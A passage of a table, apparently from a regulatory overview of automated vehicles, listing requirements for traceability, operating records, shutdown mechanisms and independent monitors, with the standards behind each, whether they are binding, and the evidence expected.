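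| Traceability | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800; EU software identification | Voluntary; binding in the EU | Links from hazards to data and tests, and proof of which version is installed |
| Operating records | UN Regulations 157 and 160; UN Regulation 185 | Binding; not yet in force | Correct triggers, protected data and a usable way to read them |
| Shutdown mechanism | UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426; China's GB 44721 | Binding; binding on new types from July 2027 | Tests of the whole stop, including with failed equipment |
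| Independent monitor | ISO 26262 and UL 4600 | Voluntary | Proof that the monitor meets the requirement alone and shares no cause of failure with the AI |
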